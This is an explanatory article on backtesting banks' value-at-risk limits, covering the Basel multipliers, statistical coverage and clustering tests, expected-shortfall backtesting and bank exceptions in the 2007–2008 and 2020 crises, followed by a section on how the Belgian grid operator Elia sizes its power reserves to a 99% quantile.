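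The difference between 97% and 99% coverage matters for capital. If losses are normally distributed, the 97% limit lies 1.88 standard deviations from the mean and the 99% limit lies 2.33, so a bank that reports its 97% limit as its 99% limit understates the 99% limit by 19%. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, calculates that the shortfall is more than 25% if losses follow a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails.

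Under the 1996 framework, a bank in the middle zone must show that its model is sound to avoid the penalty. It must explain every exception, and some explanations are more serious than others. A system that leaves out an overseas office's positions has a basic fault, while a sudden rise in market volatility may cause exceptions in nearly every model. The Basel Committee accepted that one such rise could cause ten exceptions in a short time, but it wanted supervisors to excuse a red result only in extraordinary circumstances.

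### What the multipliers correct

The penalty is an increase in the multiplier applied to the bank's modelled capital requirement, from 1.50 in the green zone up to 2.00 in the red zone. Each increase should be large enough to bring a deficient model back to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days correspond to 98% coverage. Under the normal distribution, the 98% quantile is 2.054 standard deviations and the 99% quantile is 2.326, so a limit set at the 98% quantile must grow by a factor of 1.13 to reach the standard. The multiplier for five exceptions is 1.70, which is also 1.13 times the green-zone multiplier.

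Ten exceptions correspond to 96% coverage and a quantile of 1.751. The necessary factor is 2.326/1.751 = 1.33, which again equals 2.00/1.50. The last column of the next table shows the same calculation for a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom.

| Exceptions | Multiplier | Multiplier divided by 1.50 | Factor needed, normal losses | Factor needed, fat-tailed losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 1.50 | 1.00 | – | – |
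| 5 | 1.70 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1.76 | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| 7 | 1.83 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 1.88 | 1.25 | 1.26 | 1.48 |
| 9 | 1.92 | 1.28 | 1.29 | 1.54 |
| 10 or more | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.61 |

With fat tails, the 99% quantile lies further beyond the 98% and 96% quantiles, so the same number of exceptions requires a larger correction. Under this t-distribution, five exceptions would require a multiplier of 1.87 and ten would require 2.41. The Basel Committee says concern about fat tails was an important factor in its choice of increments. Yet the increments match the normal distribution almost exactly, with no visible allowance for fatter tails. The 1996 multipliers, which ran from 3.00 to 4.00, rose in the same proportions.

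The higher multiplier offsets most, but not all, of the capital a bank saves by understating risk. Suppose losses are normal and a bank's model understates both VaR and the capital figure by 19%, so that its 99% limit covers only 97%. Averaged over the possible exception counts, its multiplier is 1.82, against 1.53 for an accurate model. Its capital is proportional to 0.81 × 1.82 = 1.47, about 4% less than the accurate bank's 1.53. A bank whose limit covers only 95% holds about 9% less, because the multiplier stops rising at ten exceptions. Deterrence therefore depends on the supervisor's power to withdraw the model.

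### The looser limits for trading desks

The bank must also backtest each trading desk that uses its model, at both the 99% and the 97.5% level. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions at 99%, or more than 30 at 97.5%, in the past 12 months, the bank must calculate that desk's capital with the regulator's standardised formula instead of the model. Twelve exceptions in 250 days amount to 95.2% coverage, and thirty amount to 88%.

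An accurate desk would have more than 12 exceptions about twice in a million years, but a desk whose 99% limit actually covers 95% would have 12 or fewer in 52% of years. That desk would rarely fail the 97.5% test. If its losses are normal and its model understates them all by the same proportion, its 97.5% limit covers 91.7%, so it would average about 21 exceptions a year, well below the 30 allowed.

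A stricter limit would cause many desks with accurate risk models to fail by chance. If a bank had 50 such desks and the cut-off were five exceptions, about five desks would fail every year. Desks must also pass a test of whether the risk model's daily profits and losses resemble those from the bank's pricing systems. This test can reveal a poor model before rare losses occur.

### Testing the count and the clustering

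Statisticians have a more general test of the count. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, compares how likely the observed record is at the claimed exception rate with how likely it is at the rate that fits best. For N exceptions in T days and a claimed rate of p, the test statistic is

LR = 2 ln { [(N/T)^N (1 − N/T)^(T−N)] / [p^N (1 − p)^(T−N)] }.

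The likelihood-ratio statistic is zero when the observed exception rate, N/T, equals the expected rate, p, and grows as the two move apart. In long records from an accurate model, it follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so the test rejects the model at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds 3.84. With T = 250 and p = 0.01, the statistic is 0.77 for four exceptions, 3.56 for six, 5.50 for seven and 12.96 for ten.

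Kupiec's test can also reject a model for being too cautious, since a year without exceptions gives a test statistic of 5.03. The Basel zones ignore overcoverage because it does not endanger the bank. The chi-squared approximation is poor for such a short record. An accurate model has no exceptions in 8.1% of years and seven or more in 1.4%, so the test rejects it 9.5% of the time instead of 5%. Christoffersen and Pelletier (2003), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, therefore use simulation to estimate how often an accurate model would produce a given value of the test statistic.

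Campbell cites Kupiec's finding that a test using one year of data has about a 65% chance of detecting a model with 97% coverage instead of 99%, and a test using two years has about a 90% chance. But a supervisor who waits for two years of data leaves a bad model in use longer.

Both Kupiec's test and the Basel zones ignore the timing of the exceptions. A bank with four exceptions is in the green zone whether they fall on consecutive days or months apart. Consecutive exceptions are more dangerous because the bank has less time to raise capital or cut its positions between losses. Many banks' methods make such runs likely. In historical simulation, a bank applies past market movements to its current portfolio and takes the 99% quantile of the resulting losses. If the past year was calm, the limit stays low for some time after markets turn volatile.

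Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, argued that correct average coverage is not enough when volatility changes over time. His test of clustering asks whether an exception is more likely on the day after another exception. Let n₀₁ be the number of quiet days followed by an exception, n₁₁ the number of exceptions followed by another, and n₀₀ and n₁₀ the numbers of quiet days and exceptions followed by a quiet day. The exception rate is q₀ = n₀₁/(n₀₀ + n₀₁) after a quiet day, q₁ = n₁₁/(n₁₀ + n₁₁) after an exception, and q over all these days together. The test statistic is

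LR = 2 ln { [q₀^n₀₁ (1 − q₀)^n₀₀ q₁^n₁₁ (1 − q₁)^n₁₀] / [q^(n₀₁+n₁₁) (1 − q)^(n₀₀+n₁₀)] },

again with a 5% threshold of 3.84. Replacing q with the claimed rate p in the denominator turns it into a joint test of coverage and clustering, with two degrees of freedom and a threshold of 5.99.

The clustering statistic is 23.5, a clear rejection, when four exceptions fall on consecutive days in the middle of a 250-day record. It is 0.13 when none of the four directly follows another, even if they fall on alternate days within a week and a half.

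Pajhede (2015), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, closes this gap by testing whether an exception is more likely when there has been at least one in the previous k days. With k = 5, the alternate-day pattern gives 15.1. Christoffersen and Pelletier instead use the waiting times between exceptions. If a 99% limit is accurate, the average wait is 100 days, and the chance of an exception tomorrow does not depend on how long ago the last one was. Too many short and long waits suggest clustering. Campbell reports that in one of their simulated settings, the waiting-time test detected an inaccurate model 46% of the time, compared with 28% for Christoffersen's original test.

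Like any measure of coverage, the Basel count also leaves out the size of a miss. Under the 1996 framework, supervisors should be more concerned about large misses, but the framework includes no formula for taking size into account.

### Capital on expected shortfall, backtest on VaR

VaR also ignores the size of losses beyond the limit. Suppose a loan has a 0.8% chance of losing $10 million and otherwise loses nothing. Its 99% VaR is zero, and would still be zero if the possible loss were $1 billion. VaR can also make diversification appear to increase risk. If a bank holds two of the $10 million loans and their defaults are independent, the chance of at least one default is about 1.6%, so the pair has a VaR of $10 million although each loan alone has a VaR of zero.

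Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst outcomes, avoids both problems. At level p it equals

ES = VaR + (average excess of losses over VaR, counting smaller losses as zero)/(1 − p).

At the 97.5% level, each loan has an expected shortfall of 0.008 × $10 million/0.025 = $3.2 million, and the pair has $6.4 million. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) notes both advantages of expected shortfall: it reflects the severity of losses beyond VaR, and it is "coherent", meaning it meets a set of conditions that includes never penalizing diversification.

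The capital chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* bases capital on 97.5% expected shortfall. For normal losses, this is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the 99% VaR of 2.33. For losses that follow a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, the expected shortfall is about 7% higher than the 99% VaR.

The backtest still uses VaR because the capital figure has no daily outcome to compare it with. Banks must calculate expected shortfall as if markets were in the worst 12 months for their portfolio in a period going back to at least 2007. They must also assume that some positions would take up to 120 days to sell. Nobody can observe what today's portfolio would have lost in such a crisis, but banks can compare the one-day VaR, which uses recent data, with the next day's result.

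The multiplier therefore corrects expected shortfall based on how many losses exceed the 99% limit. This is reasonable if a model understates all losses in the same proportion. But a model that correctly predicts how often losses exceed the limit, while understating their size, stays in the green zone even though its expected shortfall is too low.

### Can expected shortfall be backtested?

In 2011 the statistician Tilmann Gneiting proved that expected shortfall is not elicitable, and some researchers have doubted for this reason that any test could work on it directly. A risk measure is elicitable if some scoring rule gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports its true value. Quantiles such as VaR are elicitable, which is why the interval score works.

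An example at the 50% level shows why. Portfolio A always loses 1. Portfolio B loses 2 with probability 25% and otherwise nothing, so the average loss in its worst half of outcomes is also 1. If a suitable scoring rule existed, a forecast of 1 would get the best expected score for both. Now suppose a coin toss decides which portfolio the bank holds. Any forecast's expected score is then the average of its expected scores for A and B, so a forecast of 1 would still get the best one. But the bank now loses 2 with probability 12.5% and 1 with probability 50%, so the average loss in its worst half of outcomes is 1.25, and no scoring rule can give the correct forecast the best expected score in all three cases.

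*On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) concludes that backtesting with scoring rules works for VaR but not for expected shortfall. That is true of expected shortfall on its own. But scoring rules compare models, and a supervisor wants to know whether one particular model is adequate. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) also shows that models can be compared if banks report both measures, because a scoring rule exists for the pair. *Extending the application of dynamic Bayesian networks in calculating market risk* (2025) points to tests by Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely that do not require elicitability.

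Another solution is to test VaR at several levels. The 97.5% expected shortfall is the average of the VaRs at all levels from 97.5% to 100%, so a model that gets several of them right probably has a sound expected shortfall too. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) uses this idea to test expected shortfall implicitly, and the two-level desk backtest is a crude version of the same approach. Testing more levels also helps detect bad models in general. In Campbell's simulations of one year of trading, a test with four ranges of outcomes detected a model that wrongly assumed constant volatility 33.3% of the time, compared with 25.5% for Kupiec's test. Supervisors can get the data for such tests. In its 2014 edition, the Federal Reserve's market risk rule required banks to keep, for each part of the portfolio and each of the past 500 trading days, the probability their model had assigned to a result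 at least as extreme as the actual one.

A newer method, e-backtesting, works like a bet against the bank's forecasts. Suppose the bank reports a 97.5% VaR of $10 million and an expected shortfall of $12 million. These figures imply an average excess over VaR of 0.025 × $2 million = $50,000 a day, counting days below VaR as zero. The day's score is the actual excess divided by $50,000, so it averages 1 if the forecasts are right. A supervisor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets 2.5% of the current total each day. A loss below $10 million multiplies the total by 0.975. A loss of $13 million gives a score of 60 and multiplies the total by 0.975 + 0.025 × 60 = 2.475. If the forecasts are right, the chance of the total ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, so the supervisor can check every day and act as soon as it does.

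*On E-Backtesting* (2026) presents this as an answer to the weaknesses of earlier tests, many of which need restrictive assumptions or a sample size fixed in advance. But the method also makes a demanding assumption, that the reported VaR is correct. Wang and Yu (2026), in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, show that an error in VaR in either direction raises the average score above 1 even if the expected shortfall is right, so the test may reject a good forecast. Their version doesn't need reported VaRs. It uses the VaR that, among those that fit the data, gives the least evidence against the forecast, but it assumes a particular model of how volatility changes over time. A supervisor also can't simply count losses above the expected shortfall, since the count would stay the same if losses became larger but no more frequent.

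Expected shortfall can therefore be tested, though only with a VaR forecast or extra assumptions about losses. The shortage of data is harder to overcome, because losses exceed an accurate model's 97.5% VaR on only about six of 250 days. The average of those six losses has a standard error of about 6% of the expected shortfall if losses are normal, and about 16% if they follow a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. The estimate is least certain for the fat-tailed portfolios that led regulators to look beyond VaR.

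## How banks' 99% loss limits performed in crises

Banks' 99% loss limits have come under severe strain twice since the Basel Committee introduced its test, in the financial crisis that began in 2007 and in the market crash of March 2020. Both times, exceptions came in bursts after years in which many banks had almost none.

### Five US banks before and after June 2007

The most detailed evidence on the financial crisis comes from five large US banks that gave the Federal Reserve their daily trading results and value-at-risk (VaR) figures. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) compares each day's VaR limit with the next day's result. The records begin in the early 2000s for most of the banks and run through the main events of the crisis. The paper splits them at June 2007, when the market for mortgage-backed securities began to collapse.

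| Bank | Days over the limit before June 2007 | Days over the limit from June 2007 | Average crisis limit as a share of the limit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 62% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 10.0% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 78% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 5.1% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 2.7% | 53% |

The "limit needed" is the fixed limit that would have covered 99% of the bank's crisis days. Bank 5's figure for the earlier period covers only about two years, starting in 2005.

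Over the whole period, only one bank's exception rate differed significantly from 1%. Suppose a bank had bank 3's two rates, with 1,200 days before the crisis and 400 days in it. It would have about 15 exceptions in 1,600 days, or 0.9%, and Kupiec's test of the count would not reject a 1% rate, even though 14 of the 15 would fall during the crisis. O'Brien and Szerszen did detect this kind of clustering with tests of timing, which strongly rejected independence for every bank.

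The clustering tests were less useful within the crisis. Bank 2 had the worst record of the five, with losses exceeding its limit on one day in ten, but the tests detected no clustering there, probably because the exceptions were so frequent throughout. A supervisor who looked only for runs of exceptions would have missed the problem.

Bank 2's loss exceeded the day's limit by as much as 38 times the bank's average limit during the crisis. Bank 4's exceeded it by as much as 26 times its own average.

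### Why the limits looked so cautious before the crisis

Before June 2007, the average limits at banks 1 to 4 were 1.8 to 3.5 times as large as 99% coverage required. They looked this cautious partly because the limits covered only losses on the banks' positions, while the daily results also included fees, commissions and interest.

Suppose the daily profit or loss on a bank's positions is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $10 million, so its 99% VaR is $23.3 million. If the bank also earns $5 million a day in fees, its positions must lose more than $28.3 million to produce an exception. That happens on 0.24% of days, so a limit with exactly 99% coverage appears to have 99.8%.

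Going by the published averages, the limits before the crisis would have been only about 8% to 27% larger than necessary if all of each bank's average daily revenue had come from fees and similar income. Some of the revenue was trading profit, so the real excess lies between those figures and the original ones. Fee income also hid some exceptions during the crisis, so the true exception rates then must have been even higher than the table shows. US rules have excluded such income from the test since 2013.

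### Limits that adjusted over months

Three of the five banks used standard historical simulation. The five banks based their limits on one to five years of market history, depending on the bank, with an average of about three. They took about a month, on average, to add new market data.

A limit based on a long history is stable but slow to reflect changes in volatility. If losses are normally distributed, the bank's positions stay the same and market volatility suddenly doubles, losses will exceed the old 99% limit on 12.2% of days. Even if the bank adds new data every day, the limit rises only as volatile days replace calm ones in the history.

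| Length of history | Exception rate at once | After 1 month | After 6 months | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12.2% | 8.5% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 years | 12.2% | 11.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| 5 years | 12.2% | 11.5% | 7.9% | 4.8% |

After a full year of higher volatility, losses still exceed a limit based on five years of history nearly five times as often as claimed. When markets calm down, the same delay keeps the limit too wide for years.

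The banks' limits were slow to reflect changes in the size of their daily results. In the banks' records from the crisis, fluctuations lasting less than about a quarter accounted for 80% to 98% of the variation in the size of daily results, but only 10% to 22% of the variation in the limits. Jorion (2009), in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, finds the same lag in volatility estimates for US share prices. From mid-2007, an estimate based on the past year stayed below one that gave recent days more weight. Daily volatility had been unusually low in the years just before, averaging 0.7% from 2004 to 2006.

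The five banks' VaR rose together, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.82. O'Brien and Szerszen attribute this to the same slow drift at every bank over months. They doubt that it could produce the strong feedback some economists had feared, in which VaR rises at every bank at once, forces them all to sell, and makes the crisis worse.

### Faster models helped, but not enough

A GARCH model updates its volatility forecast every day, using the previous forecast and the size of the latest surprise. If σ² is today's forecast variance and ε is today's surprise, tomorrow's forecast variance is

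b₀ + b₁σ² + b₂ε².

Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, estimated b₁ at 0.59 and b₂ at 0.29 from market data up to early March 2020. With those values, a loss of three standard deviations on an otherwise normal day raises the next day's volatility forecast by about 80%. Historical simulation gives the same loss no more weight than any of the hundreds of other observations in its sample.

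O'Brien and Szerszen fitted GARCH models to each bank's past results. Before the crisis, losses exceeded the GARCH limits on 0.7% to 1.1% of days, close to the claimed 1%. During the crisis, they did so on 2.4% to 3.4% of days, and these exceptions clustered in time at only one bank. Compared with the banks' own limits, the GARCH limits reduced the crisis rate from 10.0% to 3.4% at bank 2 and from 5.1% to 2.4% at bank 4. At the other three banks, the two rates were within a percentage point of each other, and bank 5's own limits did slightly better than the GARCH limits.

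Historical simulation on the same past results did worse, with failure rates of 2.7% to 6.8% and clustered failures at every bank. Faster updating therefore helped, but even the faster method failed two to three times as often as claimed.

Models with fatter tails did not reliably solve the problem either. When O'Brien and Szerszen replaced the normal distribution in the GARCH model with a t-distribution, bank 2's crisis exception rate rose from 3.4% to 7.1%. The new model attributed the bank's extreme losses to the fat tail rather than to higher volatility, so it raised the following days' limits too little.

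The GARCH models also often overreacted to a single large loss, and at two of the three better-performing banks they predicted the size of the next day's profit or loss less accurately than the bank's own VaR did. Because they did not use the bank's current positions, they could not show a manager which desk's risk to reduce. O'Brien and Szerszen suggest combining the two approaches by applying past market movements to current positions and then fitting a volatility model to the resulting profits and losses.

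Expected shortfall, the average loss on days when losses exceed the limit, was even harder to forecast. The newer rules use it to set capital. One version of the GARCH model forecast it using a separate estimate of the tail, but during the crisis the actual average was 20% to 83% larger than the forecast, depending on the bank.

*An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017), the journal version of the study, adds data from after the crisis, when the banks' limits were too cautious again. An earlier study of six large US banks found the same sequence around Russia's 1998 debt default.

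### UBS: 79 exceptions in two years

The Swiss bank UBS had losses that exceeded its 99% limit on 16 days in the third quarter of 2007, according to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* (2007), an article in the trade magazine *Risk*. These were its first such losses since 1998. Credit Suisse exceeded its 99% limit on seven days. Some US investment banks used 95% limits, which losses should exceed on about three days a quarter. Losses exceeded the limit on ten days at Bear Stearns, five at Goldman Sachs and three at Lehman Brothers. Lehman's total was about the expected number, but it had reported none in the first half of the year, when about six would be expected.

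UBS's *Registration Document* lists 29 exceptions for 2007 and 50 for 2008. All 29 in 2007 fell in the second half of the year, on about 23% of its roughly 125 trading days. In 2008 the rate was about 20%, so the 99% limit covered only about 80% of days. Both totals are far inside the Basel test's red zone.

From 1999 to the end of 2007, UBS had 29 exceptions in roughly 2,250 days, or 1.3%. Kupiec's statistic for that record is 1.7, too low to reject the model. But the average is misleading, because all 29 exceptions came after mid-2007. An accurate model would have had about 21 before then, so having none was itself a sign that the model did not describe the bank's losses well.

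The bank used five years of history and acknowledged that its model reacted slowly to higher volatility. But slow updating alone probably cannot explain 50 exceptions, because under the assumptions of the table above, a doubling of volatility causes about 20 in the first year.

UBS also blamed a breakdown in the usual relationship between its positions and their hedges. Suppose a trader buys a corporate bond along with insurance against its default. Normally, when one falls in price, the other rises to offset the loss. Jorion explains that most risk systems tied both prices to the same underlying factor, so the gap between them could not change in the models. In 2008 the actual gap widened sharply, and banks lost money on positions that were nearly riskless according to their models.

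The mortgage losses had a similar cause. UBS had treated top-rated slices of mortgage pools like ordinary top-rated corporate bonds, although the slices could lose value suddenly once house prices fell. No choice of historical period or volatility model could have corrected this error, because the model misdescribed what the bank owned. The SFBC (2008), Switzerland's bank supervisor at the time, found that UBS did not know how exposed it was to the US subprime mortgage market until the beginning of August 2007.

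The 50 exceptions in 2008 do not include losses on those mortgage positions. UBS removed them from its regulatory VaR at the start of the year, when it moved them out of the trading book for capital purposes. It later removed some illiquid student-loan securities too.

### March 2020

As the pandemic spread, exceptions at US banks jumped in early March 2020 and stayed high for most of the month. Using confidential bank data, Abboud and colleagues at the Federal Reserve counted 57 exceptions at nine of the largest banks in the first quarter. That is an average of 6.3 per bank, while losses should exceed an accurate 99% limit about 0.6 times a quarter. On the days with exceptions, the banks' existing positions lost a total of $6.3 billion.

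Under the US rules, these exceptions would have automatically raised the multiplier on the banks' modelled capital requirements. Regulators first let banks keep their end-2019 multiplier until 30 September 2020, and later removed all exceptions between 6 and 27 March from the count. Without the temporary cap, banks subject to the rule would have needed about $3.3 billion more capital. The relief reduced their total requirement for market risk by 9%.

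Supervisors elsewhere used different methods. The Bank of England let banks offset the increase in required capital by holding less capital against risks that their VaR models left out (*Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach*, 2020). This relief was to last until September, when the regulator would review it (A&O Shearman, *UK Prudential Regulator Publishes Capital Requirements*, 2020). Australia's regulator let banks disregard exceptions from March and April, according to PwC's *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 on global market risk management*.

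The European Central Bank (ECB) left the count unchanged but lowered a separate multiplier that supervisors set to compensate for possible underestimates of market risk, according to an announcement quoted in *ECB temporarily allows lower capital requirements for market risk*, a discussion on a forum for finance professionals.

### Was it right to suspend the penalty?

The main argument for relief was that the penalty, a higher multiplier, would have raised banks' capital requirements while they were losing money on their positions. Higher volatility had already raised their VaR and therefore those requirements. Regulators feared that banks would respond to a further increase by lending less and trading less with customers, which could have deepened the recession.

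Regulators also argued that the markets, not the models, were at fault. Abboud and colleagues tested this by applying several standard models to a simple portfolio of US shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The best GARCH models had six exceptions in the quarter, and historical simulation had nine. The banks averaged 6.3, about the same as the best GARCH models, even though their portfolios were far more complicated.

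Market movements in 2020 were extreme. The S&P 500 share index fell 12% on its worst day, twice the 6% loss that marked the worst 1% of days in 2007–2009. This comparison overstates the difference between the two crises because it compares the single worst day of 2020 with a loss that the index exceeded on seven or eight days in 2007–2009.

These results show that the banks' models were no worse than the alternatives, but they do not show that the limits were adequate. If losses exceed a 99% limit six times in a quarter, the bank has too little protection, whether or not it is at fault. The multiplier is meant to make up for this shortfall, which is largest in a crisis, as well as to penalise poor modelling.

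Evidence also suggests that better models could have avoided some exceptions. In Abboud and colleagues' comparison, a GARCH model using week-old data and 2019 parameters had 11 exceptions, nearly twice as many as the same model with current data and parameters. *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023) used records from individual trading desks to test whether exceptions could be predicted from information already available, which would not be possible if the limits had fully accounted for it. A desk was more likely to have an exception if it had already had some in the past ten business days or if the VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility, was high. The link with recent exceptions became stronger during the crisis.

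The relief did the banks little harm, because the largest ones earned more from new trades during the day than they lost on the positions they already held. But those earnings depended on customers continuing to trade. A capital rule also has to work in a crisis like that of 2007–2009, when trading volumes fell sharply and banks had large trading losses.

The cap on the multiplier delayed the extra capital but left the exceptions in the record. Removing exceptions made the banks' limits look more reliable than they had been. A supervisor can waive a charge during a crisis and still keep the full count of exceptions, which anyone judging the models later will need.

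### The rules in 2026

Capital requirements should rise less in a crisis under the newer Basel standards. The old US formula added VaR under recent conditions to VaR under past stress, so requirements rose with current volatility. The newer standards use only expected shortfall under stressed conditions, which weakens the argument that a higher multiplier counts the same volatility twice.

Abboud and colleagues point out that the standards also let supervisors waive the penalties for exceptions in a crisis, both for the bank's multiplier and for its trading desks. Regulators had to improvise such relief in 2020, but the standards now provide for it.

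In the United States, the three federal bank regulators proposed their version on 19 March 2026 and took comments until 18 June. The OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, describes the proposal as generally consistent with the Basel standards. The proposal would revise the modelling rules and add a standardised formula as a fallback. The market-risk rules would apply to the largest bank holding companies and to any other bank whose trading assets and liabilities total at least $5 billion or exceed 10% of its total assets. The bulletin mentions no change to backtesting.

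Europe has repeatedly delayed its version of the new market-risk rules. In June 2025 the European Commission postponed them to January 2027, and a month later the UK regulator proposed delaying the part of its rules that covers banks' own models until January 2028.

Banks can avoid the test's capital penalty entirely by using the standardised formula. To keep its own model, a bank must collect the data, pass the tests for each desk and accept that a crisis may raise its capital requirement or force some desks onto the formula anyway. That is worthwhile only if the model saves enough capital, so banks with small or simple trading books have the least reason to keep one. A bank that switches to the formula no longer needs an accurate 99% limit to meet its capital requirement, but its managers may still rely on one to control their traders.

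## Electricity reserves sized to cover 99% or 97.5% of forecast errors

Power grids store little electricity, so supply must match demand from second to second. A shortage lowers the grid's frequency and a surplus raises it. If the frequency deviates too far, equipment disconnects, which can cause a blackout. Operators plan a day ahead using forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine, but these are always somewhat wrong, and power stations sometimes fail without warning. To cover both risks, operators pay for reserves, which are plants, batteries and large consumers that can change their output or consumption within minutes.

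Grid operators often size their reserves from a quantile of past forecast errors. In 2018, Belgium's imbalance between supply and demand had a standard deviation of 153.5 MW. If the imbalances had followed a normal distribution, shortages would have exceeded about 356 MW in 1% of quarter-hours. Elia (2023), the country's grid operator, reports that they actually exceeded 402 MW in 1% of quarter-hours. A reserve based on the normal distribution would therefore have been about 11% too small.

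### Europe's 99% rule

European grids respond to an imbalance in stages. Fast reserves across the continent stop the frequency from moving further, typically within 30 seconds. The area where the imbalance arose then uses its own restoration reserves to return the frequency to normal within 15 minutes.

As adopted, Article 157 of EU Regulation 2017/1485 (European Commission, 2017) requires an area to hold enough restoration reserve to cover its shortages at least 99% of the time, and enough in the other direction to cover its surpluses at least 99% of the time. Some areas may count slower replacement reserves toward these amounts. The reserve must also be at least as large as the biggest loss that a single failure could cause.

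A year has 35,040 quarter-hours. A limit with exactly 99% coverage leaves about 350 of them, or 88 hours, uncovered in each direction. If the true coverage is 97%, it leaves about 1,050, or 263 hours. Shortages would then exceed the reserve for a total of about 11 days a year instead of less than four.

Operators can detect such a shortfall much faster than bank supervisors can, because they observe 140 times as many outcomes each year. Imbalances in neighbouring quarter-hours are correlated, but even if a year's record were equivalent to only 900 independent observations, the standard error at 99% coverage would be 0.33 percentage points. Coverage of 97% would be six standard errors below the target.

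Under the rule, operators measure the 99% coverage on the same historical record they use to set the reserve. That record must cover at least a full year and end no more than six months before the calculation. A reserve that covers 99% of last year's imbalances can therefore cover a smaller share next year if new wind farms have made errors larger. The regulation requires operators to take expected changes into account but does not specify how.

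### How Elia turns past errors into megawatts

Until 2019, Elia set its reserve against shortages once a year. It now calculates its needs every morning before 7 a.m. for each quarter-hour of the next day, using a method described in Elia (2024).

Elia starts with two years of imbalances, about 70,000 quarter-hours, and removes the quarter-hours affected by large plant failures, exceptional events or bad data. It then looks for past quarter-hours similar to the one it is preparing for, comparing the time of day and forecasts of wind, solar output, demand and temperature. One algorithm sorts the history into 15 clusters of similar conditions and picks the matching cluster. Another picks the 3,500 most similar quarter-hours. Elia combines the two selections, counting a quarter-hour twice if it appears in both, and fits a smooth probability curve to their imbalances.

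Only about 35 of 3,500 observations lie beyond a 99% quantile, and many of those may come from the same few days. The estimate of that quantile is therefore much less certain than one would expect from the size of the database.

Plant failures are too rare to estimate from two years of data, so Elia models them separately. It assumes that a nuclear reactor fails 1.6 times a year and a combined-cycle gas plant 5.2 times, and that each failure affects the balance for eight hours. It also assumes that plants fail independently of one another. If E is the forecast error and O the capacity lost to failures, the probability of a total shortage of x is

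P(E + O = x) = Σ P(E = x − y) · P(O = y),

where the sum runs over every possible loss y. Statisticians call this a convolution. Elia splits the resulting distribution into shortages and surpluses and takes the 99% quantile of each. If shortages occur about half the time, a limit that covers 99% of shortages covers about 99.5% of all quarter-hours, so the method may be somewhat stricter than the regulation.

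A reserve sized to the 99% quantile may still not cover the most serious single failure. A reactor that fails 1.6 times a year, for eight hours each time, is unexpectedly out for 12.8 hours, or 0.15% of the year. Belgium had five reactors of about 1,000 MW in 2018. At that rate, at least one would have been unexpectedly out for about 0.7% of the year, which is less than the 1% that the reserve leaves uncovered.

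For each quarter-hour, Elia takes the highest of three figures: the calculated quantile, the largest imbalance that the failure of a single plant or cable could cause, and the reserve that would have covered 99% of past imbalances. It then takes the highest quarter-hourly result in each four-hour block. For shortages, the quantile is usually not the highest figure, so one of the other two usually sets the requirement. For surpluses, the quantile can be the highest when the undersea cable to Britain is importing, because a cable failure would then cause a shortage. If the cable failed while exporting, it would leave Belgium with a large surplus.

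An error in the calculated quantile therefore often does not affect the reserve against shortages, because the minimum is larger, but it can leave too little reserve against surpluses.

### The reliability Elia published

In the Elia-funded study *Dynamic dimensioning approach for operating reserves*, De Vos, Stevens and colleagues tested daily sizing before Elia adopted it. They trained the algorithms on data from 2015 and early 2016 and tested them on the following 12 months, after adjusting the data for the wind and solar capacity expected in 2020. The target was 99.9%, Belgium's standard at the time.

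| Method | Average coverage | Shortages, fifth of periods with the highest need | Shortages, fifth with the lowest need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed for the year | 99.93% | 99.86% | 99.96% |
| Daily, by cluster | 99.90% | 99.89% | 99.91% |
| Daily, by nearest neighbours | 99.89% | 99.84% | 99.91% |

The fixed reserve's coverage exceeded its target on average, but the reserve fell short 3.5 times as often in the riskiest fifth of periods as in the safest fifth. The cluster method made coverage nearly equal across risk levels and reduced the average reserve against shortages from 1,417 to 1,365 MW. The reserve ranged from 1,270 MW on low-risk days to 1,616 MW on high-risk days.

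These differences come from very few misses. A fifth of a year has about 7,000 quarter-hours, so 99.86% coverage means about ten misses and 99.89% about eight. The nearest-neighbour method did no better than the fixed reserve in the periods it rated riskiest, where both covered 99.84%. De Vos and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison at lower targets, with plant failures removed. The cluster method's advantage in risky periods grew substantially, which is better evidence that it works.

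The results come from a simulation on past data, so they do not show how often Elia's reserves have been sufficient since 2020. The target has also changed to 99.0%, which allows ten times as many misses as the target in the study, although the requirement that reserves at least cover the largest failure prevents many of them.

### What fills the gap

Elia describes its reserve as covering only "reasonable risks". When an imbalance exceeds the reserve, customers usually keep their power because the operator has other ways to correct it. A shortage in Belgium can cancel out a surplus in another country, so neither country has to use reserves. This netting replaced 401 GWh of balancing energy in 2018. Plants without a reserve contract may also offer power on the day.

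If that is not enough, Elia can publish a warning asking for more offers, use the rest of any offers it has partly accepted, and start plants that are too slow to qualify as reserves. As a last resort, it can order plants and consumers to change their output or consumption. In a surplus, it would first order cuts to solar and wind production. Elia must explain most of these interventions to the regulator within 15 working days.

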